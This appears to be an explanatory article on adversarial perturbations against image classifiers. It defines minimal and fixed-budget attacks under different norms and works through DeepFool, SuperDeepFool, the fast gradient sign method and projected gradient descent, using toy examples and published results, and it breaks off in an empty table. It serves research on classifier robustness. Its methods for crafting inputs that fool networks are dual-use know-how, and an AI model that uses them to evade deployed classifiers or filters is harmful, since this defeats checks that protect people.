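# Adversarial perturbations: the smallest changes that fool a neural network the adversary knows in full

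## What is an adversarial perturbation?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make a neural network give a different answer. Strictly, it is the smallest such change. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Researchers usually assume a white-box adversary, who knows the whole network, including its weights, but can alter only the picture.

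A well-known example appears in the opening figure of *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015). The paper introduced a method, also called DeepFool, for estimating the smallest change that fools a network. In the figure, a network labels the original image "whale". DeepFool changes the label to "turtle" with a hardly perceptible perturbation. The fast gradient sign method, an older and faster technique that takes a single step, also changes the label to "turtle", but its perturbation is larger. Both altered images are adversarial examples, meaning an original plus a perturbation. DeepFool's perturbation is only an estimate of the smallest one, because the method isn't guaranteed to find the true minimum.

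### Pixels, logits and the decision boundary

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, its brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a colour image has three. The images in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) range from handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers, to colour photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers. An image is therefore a point in a space with one dimension for each number, and changing the image moves the point.

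The network uses these numbers to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each class. Finally, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order, so the label is the class with the largest logit.

A toy case with four pixels and two classes shows the parts at work. Take the image x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4). Suppose that the logit for "whale" is four times the third pixel, and that the logit for "turtle" is three times the first pixel plus 0.5. Then "whale" scores 3.6, "turtle" scores 1.1, and the label is "whale" by a gap of 2.5. (In a real network the logits come out of many layers of computation, but the vocabulary is the same.)

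The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two classes tie. In the toy case, it contains every image for which four times the third pixel equals three times the first plus 0.5. Images on one side get the label "whale" and those on the other get "turtle", so an adversary who wants to change an image's label has to move it across the boundary.

The input gradient is the direction in input space in which a score rises fastest, and anyone who has the weights can compute it. For the gap between the toy network's two logits, the gradient is (−3, 0, 4, 0). Brightening the first pixel by a small amount shrinks the gap by three times that amount, darkening the third shrinks it by four times that amount, and changing the other two has no effect. The gap closes fastest when the input moves against the gradient, along (3, 0, −4, 0). The toy network has the same gradient everywhere, but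 a deep network's gradient varies from one image to the next, so the best direction at the start may not stay best as the image changes.

### The size of a change

"Smallest" needs a measure of size, and the literature uses four, all called norms. For a perturbation r with entries r₁, r₂ and so on, the general formula is

‖r‖ₚ = (|r₁|ᵖ + |r₂|ᵖ + …)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is the Euclidean length. The limiting cases are ℓ0, the number of values that change, and ℓ∞, the largest change to any single value. The table gives all four measures for two perturbations of the four-pixel image.

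| Norm | What it measures | A = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | B = (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of values changed | 2 | 4 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.25 |

A is smaller by ℓ0 and ℓ1, B is smaller by ℓ∞, and they are equal by ℓ2. Even with the same ℓ2 length, two perturbations can affect the network very differently if they point in different directions. A points exactly opposite the gradient and ties the two logits at 2.0. B leaves "whale" at 2.6 and "turtle" at 1.85, so the label doesn't change.

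Perturbations measured by different norms also look different on real images. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes changes under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ as a slight blur over all the pixels, and changes under ℓ1 as something like salt-and-pepper noise on a few. A network that resists one kind well may do much worse against the other. Comparisons of perturbation size also depend on small differences in convention. In a colour image, for example, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once under ℓ0 however many of its three colour values change, while an earlier attack counted each value separately, so the same altered pixel could count as three.

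### The smallest change

With a norm in hand, the strict definition is an optimisation problem. Given an image x, find the perturbation r that achieves

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖ subject to label(x + r) ≠ label(x), with every entry of x + r between 0 and 1

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call Δ(x), the distance from the image x to the nearest point where the label changes, the robustness of the classifier at x. Their formula uses the ℓ2 norm and omits the last condition, that the result be a valid image. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which started this line of work, included that condition.

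In the toy case the ℓ2 answer is perturbation A, so Δ(x) = 0.5. (Strictly, a tie is not yet a new label, and the adversary has to go a hair further.) The other norms give other answers:

- Under ℓ1 the cheapest route is to spend everything on the third pixel, the most influential one, and darken it by 0.625.
- Under ℓ∞ it is to brighten the first pixel and darken the third by about 0.36 each. The remaining two pixels may then move by up to the same amount, or not at all, without affecting the size or the label. There are thus many smallest perturbations, a possibility that Szegedy and colleagues allow for in general.
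- Under ℓ0 one pixel is enough, but it has to be the third. Brightening the first pixel alone would mean raising it by 0.83, to 1.03, which is brighter than white. Here the condition that the image be valid does real work.

If the perturbed picture is to be stored, its pixels must also have valid values, which are normally whole numbers from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner solve the problem with continuous values and then round. Rounding hardly affects an attack that shifts pixels by a tenth of the full range, but their perturbations were so small that rounding spoiled some of them. They therefore counted an attack as successful only if it still fooled the network after rounding.

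The problem as stated so far is untargeted, because any new label will do. In the targeted version, the adversary chooses a class t in advance, and the condition becomes label(x + r) = t. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem this way, looking for the closest image that the network assigns to a chosen class. Solving the targeted problem for every class other than the current one and keeping the smallest solution gives the untargeted minimum. The smallest targeted perturbation is therefore never smaller than the untargeted one for the same image, and for some targets it can be much larger. Because the size of "the smallest change" depends on the target, Carlini and Wagner report targeted results for the easiest wrong class, the hardest, and one picked at random.

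Δ(x) belongs to a single image. To get one number for a whole classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide it by the length of the image itself and average over the data:

ρ_adv = average over x of Δ(x) / ‖x‖₂

The division makes the result a proportion, so a value of 0.01 means that, on average, a change one hundredth the size of the image is enough to fool the network. In the toy case, the ratio for the one image is 0.5 / 1.12, or about 0.45, which is a very large change. For two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, DeepFool's estimates were 0.0027 and 0.0019.

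### A budget instead of a minimum

Much of the literature uses a different definition, which doesn't require the change to be the smallest that fools the network. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, counts an altered input as a valid adversarial example if the network misclassifies it and its distance from the original is at most ε, a budget fixed beforehand. In the toy case, an ℓ2 budget of 0.4 allows no adversarial examples, and a budget of 0.6 allows infinitely many.

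On security grounds, Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. A minimal perturbation leaves the image right at the boundary, where a slight adjustment of the classifier would restore the old label. Someone who wants to get past a filter will instead use the whole budget to maximise the lead of the best wrong class over the right one. With a budget of 0.6 in the toy case, this adversary moves the image by (0.36, 0, −0.48, 0), and "turtle" wins by 2.18 to 1.68, rather than by the tiny margin that a minimal perturbation gives.

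This is a fair description of attackers, but the minimum is still useful because it determines the answer to the budget question. An adversarial example exists within budget ε exactly when Δ(x) is no larger than ε. Knowing Δ(x) therefore answers the question for every ε, while a test at one budget answers it only for that budget.

The same holds for a whole set of images. Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under every perturbation within ε. Suppose that five images have minimal distances of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, where 0 means that the network misclassifies the unperturbed image. These distances determine robust accuracy at every ε. It is 80% at ε = 0, 60% at 0.2, 40% at 0.4, 20% at 0.6, and 0% from 0.8 on. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, in which robust accuracy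 at ε is the fraction of inputs whose minimal distance exceeds ε.

Comparing networks at a single budget ε can mislead, because one network may look more robust at a small ε and another at a large one. In one test, moving ε away from the standard setting of RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks, changed the rank of nearly every defence. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, 17 defences moved by at least five places under the ℓ2 norm.

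Biggio and Roli have a second complaint, that minimal perturbations support only a statement about the average level of change and no worst-case guarantee. That is right about a summary such as ρ_adv, which can look healthy while some images sit very close to the boundary. It is not right about the individual distances, from which the full curve follows. (In practice nobody has the exact distances for a large network, only estimates that may be too high, and a curve drawn from them is too optimistic to the same degree.)

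### What counts as a wrong answer

The formula for Δ(x) compares the new label with the network's earlier label. One could equally compare it with the truth. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in use, often without any comment on the choice:

- Prediction change: the label of the altered input differs from the network's label for the original.
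- Corrupted instance: the label of the altered input differs from the true label of the original.
- Error region: the label of the altered input differs from the true label of the altered input.

The first two definitions differ when the network already misclassifies the original image. If a picture of a turtle is labelled "whale", the smallest perturbation is zero under the corrupted-instance definition. Under the prediction-change definition it is larger than zero, and it might even correct the mistake. Carlini and colleagues note that many papers, though not all, avoid the problem by starting only from images that the network classifies correctly.

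The error-region definition matters when the change is big enough to alter the input's correct answer. Diochnos and colleagues show this with a very simple classifier, which answers "yes" only if every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists four bits, while the learned rule lists those four and 96 others. For a random input, changing the learned rule's answer usually means flipping every listed bit that is 0, about 50 on average. Making its answer wrong takes only about two flips, because setting the true rule's four bits to 1 changes the correct answer to "yes" while the learned rule still gives "no". The classifier is therefore very robust if an adversarial example has to change its answer, but fragile under the error-region definition, which only requires the answer to be wrong. The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. A classifier that is never wrong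 has no adversarial examples in the error-region sense, yet its predictions still change somewhere, as they should.

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition for this reason. But it requires the true label of the altered input, and as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, such labels usually do not exist. Experimenters instead assume that a small enough change leaves the true class alone. If that holds, and the network was right about the original, all three definitions agree. The assumption seems safe for the whale, since nobody would see a turtle in the second row of the figure. It is not safe for every perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues deliberately enlarged their perturbations of handwritten digits and found that this could really turn a 1 into a 7, in which case a network that answers "7" is correct.

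The definition does not depend on whether a person would notice the perturbation. It measures size with a norm, which combines differences between numbers, and Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the norms perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person. The smallest perturbation under ℓ2 may therefore be invisible or plain to see. Whether the perturbation should have to be small at all depends on the task. Someone disguising a malicious program can change as much of it as they like, provided that it still does its harm.

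Carlini and colleagues accept that norm-limited changes are a poor match for what real attackers do. They still defend using them because the limits are precise enough to test against, and because a network that fails under such mild conditions will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. Passing the test does not prove that a network is safe under other conditions.

### Where the idea and the name come from

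People were deliberately misleading classifiers well before deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace the research back to 2004 and to spam filters, which then used simple linear rules. A spammer could evade them by misspelling a few incriminating words or adding some innocent ones, while keeping the message readable. For a while, it seemed that nonlinear classifiers might resist such attacks. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of malicious files past one such classifier, which they attributed to a transformation that was hard to invert.

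Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, showed that no inversion was necessary. They used gradient descent to lower the classifier's score while staying within a maximum distance of the original, which is now called the fixed-budget problem. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, they made a linear classifier mistake a 3 for a 7, although the altered image only weakly resembled a 7. Their main target was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Removing a keyword might break the file, so they only added keywords. This restriction serves the same purpose as the valid-image condition for pictures. Five to ten additions were nearly always enough to evade a linear classifier.

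Szegedy and colleagues found the same phenomenon that year. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, not how to attack them. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, expecting something meaningful, such as a different background or a reshaped object. Instead, they found changes that the eye could barely detect, for every image they tried and on all the networks they studied. They named the altered images "adversarial examples". They noted that computing the smallest change exactly is hard in general, so they used an approximation.

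## How is the smallest change computed from the network's weights?

Scionis and colleagues point out that no formula directly gives the smallest change for a deep network. For a linear classifier, such a formula can be derived in a few lines of algebra. DeepFool, the method behind the whale picture, applies the linear formula repeatedly to a network that is only roughly linear. This is fast, but the change it finds is often larger than necessary. A later method, SuperDeepFool, removes much of the excess.

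### The linear case

A linear classifier with two classes computes one score, f(x) = w·x + b. Here w contains one weight per input value, w·x is the sum of each input value times its weight, and b is a constant. The sign of the score determines the label, so the decision boundary is the set of inputs where f(x) = 0. The toy network with four pixels has this form if f is the difference between its two logits, with w = (−3, 0, 4, 0) and b = −0.5.

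A perturbation r changes the score by exactly w·r:

f(x + r) = w·(x + r) + b = f(x) + w·r

To reach the boundary, the adversary therefore needs w·r = −f(x). The product w·r equals ‖w‖ ‖r‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and r, and a cosine is never larger than 1. A perturbation of length ‖r‖ can thus change the score by at most ‖w‖ ‖r‖, and nothing shorter than |f(x)| / ‖w‖ can reach the boundary. Exactly one perturbation of that length does reach it, and it lies along the line of w:

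r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

Geometrically, this is the perpendicular from the point x to the boundary.

If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and ‖w‖² is 25. (These numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic and are not pixel values.) The smallest change is therefore r = −(20/25)(3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), which has length 4. The new point is (0.6, 0.8), where the score is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0.

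The distance from x to the boundary is the score divided by the length of w, so the score alone doesn't determine it. Multiplying w and b by ten would raise the score at x from 20 to 200, but the boundary would not move, and the distance would still be 200/50 = 4.

Under ℓ∞, the distance is the largest change to any single value, so it is best to move every value by the same amount t, each in the direction that lowers the score. In the example this lowers the score by 3t + 4t = 7t, so t has to be 20/7, or about 2.86, and the new point is (0.14, 1.14). Under ℓ1, the distance is the sum of the changes, so it is best to change only the value with the largest weight, by 20/4 = 5. Dividing the toy network's gap of 2.5 by 5, 7 and 4 gives the ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 distances of 0.5, 0.36 and 0.625 found earlier.

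### DeepFool: the linear formula, repeated

The boundary of a deep network is curved, and w changes from place to place. But close to any given image the score is approximately linear:

f(x + r) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·r

The input gradient ∇f(x) replaces w. Backpropagation, also used to train networks, computes it in one forward and one backward pass through the network.

The gradient can be computed from the weights, as in a small network with two inputs and two hidden units. One unit computes max(0, x₁ + x₂), the other computes max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the score is twice the first unit minus the second. At the point (3, 1) the units output 4 and 2, so the score is 6. Both units are active, so the gradient is the sum of each unit's input weights multiplied by its output weight, which is 2(1, 1) − (1, −1) = (1, 3). A unit stuck at zero would add nothing. The linear formula then gives r = −(6/10)(1, 3)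 = (−0.6, −1.8). At the new point (2.4, −0.8) the units output 1.6 and 3.2, and the score is exactly 0. The formula is exact here because both units stay active throughout the step. In a deep network many units switch on or off even over short distances, so one step is usually not enough.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore repeat the step. For two classes, DeepFool works as follows:

1. Compute the score and its gradient at the current point.
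2. Move by −f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖², the smallest change that would reach the boundary if the network were linear.
3. If the label is still the original one, go back to the first step from the new point.
4. Add up all the moves and multiply the total by 1.02.

The last step is there because the search often converges to the boundary without crossing it. A good example is f(x) = ‖x‖² − 1, whose boundary is a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The gradient is 2x. Starting from (2, 0), the second coordinate stays at zero and the first changes like this:

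| First coordinate | Score | Gradient | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | −0.75 |
| 1.25 | 0.5625 | 2.5 | −0.225 |
| 1.025 | 0.0506 | 2.05 | −0.0247 |
| 1.0003 | 0.0006 | 2.0006 | −0.0003 |

The point gets very close to 1 but never passes it, because the score curves upwards and its tangent always reaches zero a little before the score does. After three moves the total is −0.9997. DeepFool then multiplies this by 1.02 to get −1.0197, which puts the point at 0.980, inside the circle. The true distance is 1, so DeepFool's answer is 2% too long, entirely because of this multiplication.

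In one dimension, this is Newton's method for finding where a function is zero. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues identify the general procedure as a version of Newton's method for problems with more unknowns than equations. This explains why the remaining distance in the table falls so quickly, from 1 to 0.25, 0.025 and 0.0003.

Real code needs a few more safeguards. Followed literally, the procedure would loop forever in the circle example, because it checks the label before it lengthens the total. The version in CleverHans, a public library of attack code, stops after at most 50 rounds. It also adds 0.00001 to the score gap in each round, which would be enough in this example to carry the point across on the fourth move. After every move, it clips the image to the valid range.

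### Many classes, and why the whale became a turtle

With more than two classes there is a separate boundary between the current class and each of the others. For each other class k, DeepFool takes the gap between the two logits and the difference between their gradients. The estimated distance to that boundary is

distance to class k = |logit gap| / ‖gradient difference‖

DeepFool computes this ratio for every class, steps towards the boundary with the smallest ratio, and then recomputes the ratios at the new point. If the network were linear, the region with the current label would be a polyhedron, and the method would reach its nearest face in a single step.

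The nearest boundary may not belong to the runner-up, the class with the second-highest logit. Suppose the runner-up trails by 2 and another class trails by 3, but their gradient differences have lengths 1 and 3. The distances to their boundaries are then 2/1 = 2 and 3/3 = 1. The other class's boundary is closer because its gap closes three times as fast.

This is how an untargeted attack makes a network label a photograph of a whale as a turtle. The search repeatedly moved toward whichever boundary looked closest and stopped at the first point with a new label, so nobody chose "turtle" in advance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not report whether "turtle" was the network's second guess for that photograph, and the method does not require it to be. Another photograph of a whale could well end up in a different class.

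ImageNet classifiers usually have a thousand classes, and computing a gradient for every one takes a lot of computation. CleverHans therefore considers by default only the ten classes with the highest logits, including the current one. This is normally sensible, but the ratio might be smallest for a class outside the top ten, in which case the search misses the nearest boundary. Scionis and colleagues make a similar choice in their 2026 test suite, where they add searches aimed at the nine most likely wrong classes and accept any wrong label found along the way.

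The choice of target class also matters in practice. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, call it naive to pick target classes by the network's confidence alone. Their method instead picks them by assuming that the network is almost linear around the image, which is also the assumption behind DeepFool's ratio. They compared it with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Their method matched AutoAttack's successes, fooled the networks on some further images, and ran five times faster.

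The many-class version adapts to other norms in the same way as the linear formula does. For ℓ∞, DeepFool divides each logit gap by the sum of the absolute entries of the gradient difference and changes every input value by the same amount.

### What DeepFool measured in 2015

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran DeepFool on six networks of the time and compared it with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every value by the same amount ε, and with the slower search of Szegedy and colleagues. The perturbation sizes below are average ℓ2 lengths relative to the image, followed by the computation time per image. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

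| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Szegedy and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | not reported |
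| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | not reported |

On the two ImageNet networks, the fast gradient sign method needed changes about 13 and 25 times as large as DeepFool's. DeepFool's perturbations were only 4% to 23% smaller than those from the older search, but it found them at least 30 times faster, usually in fewer than three rounds. That speed made it practical to measure the robustness of networks on ImageNet, which, according to Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, nobody had done before.

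If an ImageNet image's values have a root-mean-square of 128 on the scale from 0 to 255, a relative size of 0.0019 means a root-mean-square change of about a quarter of one brightness level. The paper describes a perturbation 1,000 times smaller than the image, which is a generous rounding of its own averages, about 1/370 and 1/530.

The comparison with the fast gradient sign method also somewhat favors DeepFool. DeepFool fits each perturbation to its image, while the fast method used a single ε for a whole dataset, set to the smallest value that fooled the network on 90% of the images, so many images got a larger perturbation than they needed. Measuring by ℓ2 also puts the fast method at a disadvantage, because it changes every value equally. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured both methods by ℓ∞ on the four smaller networks, the fast method's perturbations were only about two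 to three times as large as DeepFool's (0.024 against 0.008 for Network in Network, for example). DeepFool was still clearly better, but much of the 13-fold and 25-fold gaps probably comes from the choice of norm and the shared ε.

### Two ways to end up with too large a change

DeepFool's inventors called it greedy, though they believed its answers to be good approximations. Small examples show how it can go wrong.

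The search can overshoot the boundary. Suppose it starts inside the same circle as before, at (0.5, 0). The score is −0.75 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the first move is 0.75 to the right, to (1.25, 0). The label has changed, so the search stops. But the boundary was only 0.5 away, so the perturbation is 50% too long even before the extra 2% is added. This happens because the tangent at a point inside the circle reaches zero beyond the boundary, rather than short of it as it did from outside.

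DeepFool can also drift sideways. Let the score be f(x) = x₁x₂ and start at (2, 1). The nearest boundary point is (2, 0), a distance of 1. But the gradient at the start is (1, 2), because lowering x₁ also lowers the product. The first move therefore goes diagonally to (1.6, 0.2) and the second to about (1.575, 0.003), and the search settles at (1.575, 0). The total change is (−0.425, −1), with length 1.086, which is about 9% longer than necessary because the movement in x₁ was unnecessary. DeepFool is greedy in the sense that each move is the shortest one for the linear approximation at the current point, regardless of the distance from the original image, and no later move undoes the drift.

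With many classes, DeepFool may also miss the nearest boundary. The boundary that looks nearest from the original image may curve away, while one that looked more distant bends closer. DeepFool can change its choice of class from one round to the next, but it doesn't return to the original image to try the alternatives.

On real networks the excess was large. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 42 implementations of ℓ2 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, four of them defended. It took the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image, and scored every attack by how close it came to these best results over the whole range of budgets, with 100 as a perfect score. Two implementations of DeepFool scored 40.6 and 32.3, among the five worst, while the best attack, a later method called DDN, scored 92.9. The score compares areas under curves, so it is not a ratio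 of perturbation lengths. DeepFool needed much less computation, however. The better of its two implementations used about 510 forward and backward passes per image and finished in 21 seconds, while DDN used about 2,000 passes and took 278 seconds.

### SuperDeepFool: meeting the boundary at a right angle

The smallest ℓ2 perturbation has two properties that one can check. It ends on the boundary, so any shortened version of it leaves the label unchanged. And where the boundary is smooth, it meets the boundary at a right angle, because otherwise a small slide along the boundary would bring the end point closer to the original image. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, tested DeepFool for both. (Moosavi-Dezfooli is also DeepFool's first author.)

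The first test scaled down DeepFool's perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18 network. The share of fooled images fell sharply only at about 90% of full length. Perturbations that ended on the boundary would have stopped fooling the network as soon as they were shortened, so a typical one went roughly a tenth of its length too far.

The second test measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at the perturbation's end point. The cosine is 1 when the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle. DeepFool averaged 0.89 on LeNet, a small, simple network, 0.14 on ResNet-18, and 0.21 on a Wide ResNet, a larger network. The last two averages correspond to angles of around 80 degrees, so DeepFool's perturbations were nearly parallel to the boundary on the deeper networks.

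SuperDeepFool corrects the direction with one extra operation:

1. Run DeepFool until the label changes, and call the point it reaches x̃.
2. At x̃, compute w, the gradient of the new class's logit minus the gradient of the original class's logit. This is the direction perpendicular to the boundary there.
3. Keep only the part of the perturbation that lies along w. With x₀ as the original image, the new point is x₀ + [(x̃ − x₀)·w / ‖w‖²] w.
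4. If this point still has the original label, start again from it. Otherwise stop.

In the example with f(x) = x₁x₂, DeepFool ended at (1.575, 0), where the gradient is (0, 1.575). The part of the perturbation (−0.425, −1) along this gradient is (0, −1), which is the smallest perturbation. One correction was enough because the boundary is straight there. If the boundary is curved, the corrected point may fall short of it, and the next round of DeepFool moves the point the rest of the way.

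The correction doesn't fix overshooting. In the example that starts inside the circle, the perturbation already points in the right direction but is too long. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues therefore finish with a line search, which shortens the perturbation until it only just changes the label. They also tried the line search on DeepFool alone, which separates the effect of overshooting from that of a wrong direction. On an undefended Wide ResNet, it shortened DeepFool's perturbations by about a sixth, but they were still nearly twice the size of SuperDeepFool's, so most of the excess came from the direction.

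The next table gives the median ℓ2 size of the perturbations and the average number of gradient computations per image.

| Network | DeepFool: size | DeepFool: gradients | SuperDeepFool: size | SuperDeepFool: gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 | 14 | 0.09 | 25 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.29 | 19 | 0.10 | 32 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.31 | 23 | 0.09 | 37 |
| ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples, ImageNet | 1.36 | 34 | 0.80 | 49 |
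| Defended network, MNIST | 5.31 | 43 | 1.37 | 52 |

On the three undefended networks, the perturbations shrank to about a third of their former size, but finding them took 60% to 80% more computation. The 2015 figures for CaffeNet and GoogLeNet could be too high by a similar factor, though this is a guess based on other networks.

SuperDeepFool's advantage over the best of the other methods is mainly that it needs fewer gradient computations. On the undefended ResNet-50, three competitors reached a median of 0.10, hardly more than SuperDeepFool's 0.09, but they used between 100 and 1,000 gradient computations, compared with SuperDeepFool's 37. On the defended MNIST network, one competitor did slightly better, with 1.26, but used about twenty times as many gradient computations as SuperDeepFool.

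Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also varied how often the correction takes place. On a small CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool without correction gave a median perturbation size of 0.15. Correcting after every DeepFool move reduced it to 0.13, correcting after every three moves to 0.11, and correcting only once the label had changed to 0.10. Making three corrections after each move gave 0.14, which was worse than making one. They speculate that this is because each correction shortens the perturbation, so several in a row may undo the progress towards the boundary.

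Even the corrected perturbations do not meet the boundary at a right angle on average. SuperDeepFool's cosines were 0.72 on ResNet-18 and 0.80 on the Wide ResNet, or about 44 and 37 degrees from the perpendicular. That is much better than 80 degrees, but it suggests that many of these perturbations are still not the smallest possible. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that DeepFool's moves converge to the boundary if the gradient varies slowly enough and never gets too small, and if a boundary point lies close enough to the start. They also prove that repeated corrections either line the perturbation up with the gradient or shrink it to zero. They have no such proof for alternating the two operations, and no proof that the result is the smallest perturbation overall.

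An inaccurate search can distort comparisons between networks as well as the measured sizes of the perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made this criticism of the fast gradient sign method in 2015, and it later applied to DeepFool too. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. With DeepFool, the median perturbation was 0.90 with the layer and 0.40 without it, which suggests that max-pooling more than doubles the network's robustness. SuperDeepFool found smaller perturbations, 0.21 with the layer and 0.16 without it, which puts the improvement from max-pooling at only about 30%.

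SuperDeepFool is mainly for untargeted ℓ2 attacks. A targeted version fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 98.2% of images, and its inventors could not explain the failures. An ℓ∞ version found smaller perturbations than DeepFool on one defended network, with a median size of 0.019 compared with 0.031. Neither DeepFool nor SuperDeepFool is among the seven search methods that Scionis and colleagues chose for their 2026 test suite.

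## How do other methods search for small changes?

DeepFool is fast because it relies on a formula that is exact for linear classifiers. Most other methods use general-purpose optimisation and have to balance changing the label against keeping the perturbation small. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, while fixed-budget attacks solve the easier problem of finding any that does so within a size limit ε.

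### The penalty method of 2013

A label is awkward to optimise. It jumps from one class to another, and between jumps it has no gradient to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition that the new label be t with a penalty. For an image x, they minimised

c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, t), with every entry of x + r between 0 and 1

The loss is typically cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to t. It is high when that probability is low.

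The constant c sets the penalty on the size of the change. If c is large, the best solution is to leave the image alone, and if c is close to zero, the optimiser lowers the loss almost regardless of how far it moves the image. Szegedy and colleagues tried different values of c to find the one that gave the closest image with the label t. (They describe looking for the smallest c that works, but in this formula the largest c that works gives the smallest change.) For each c they used box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from recent gradients and keeps every pixel within its limits.

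This procedure would find the true minimum if the loss were convex, with a single valley. A deep network's loss has many valleys, so the optimiser can settle in the wrong one and return a larger change than necessary.

The changes were still small. On 64 images for AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average distortion was 0.0065. Szegedy and colleagues define distortion as the root-mean-square change per value on a scale from 0 to 1, so this is about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps. In the examples they print, the network labels every altered image "ostrich". The average distortion for their MNIST classifiers was roughly ten to twenty times as large, between 0.058 and 0.14.

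The price was time. Each image needs several complete optimisations, which made the method far slower than DeepFool.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a method that needs only one gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ loss(x, y))

Here y is the correct class, and each value moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In the four-pixel toy network, the method with ε = 0.4 brightens the first pixel by 0.4 and darkens the third by 0.4. This closes the gap between the logits by 2.8, more than the 2.5 needed. An ε of 0.36 would have been enough, but the method doesn't search for the smallest ε that works.

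In the best-known example, GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, changed its label for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon" after a perturbation with ε = 0.007. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) recount this in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. After GoogLeNet rescales the image, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the formula gives the most damaging change possible within ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and changes with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network, the formula is exact only if the gradient keeps its signs over the whole step, but it often still works well. With the same ε, it made a deeper network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits. The other 10.6% might still have adversarial examples within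 ε that a single step missed.

### Many steps within a budget

Taking many short steps, with a new gradient for each, reduces this problem. Carlini and Wagner credit the refinement to Kurakin and colleagues. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied it in detail under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD:

x_new = Π(x_old + α · sign(∇ loss(x_old, y)))

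The step size α is smaller than ε. If a step leaves the ε-ball, the set of all images within ε of the original, the projection Π returns the image to the nearest point of the ball. Under ℓ∞, Π clips each value to within ε of its original. Under ℓ2, it shortens the perturbation to length ε without changing its direction.

The projection also corrects the sideways drift that affects DeepFool. With the score f(x) = x₁x₂ and the starting point (2, 1), the boundary is at distance 1, but DeepFool's perturbation had length 1.086. Suppose that PGD has an ℓ2 budget of 1.05 and takes steps of length 0.5 directly against the gradient:

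| Step | Perturbation | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
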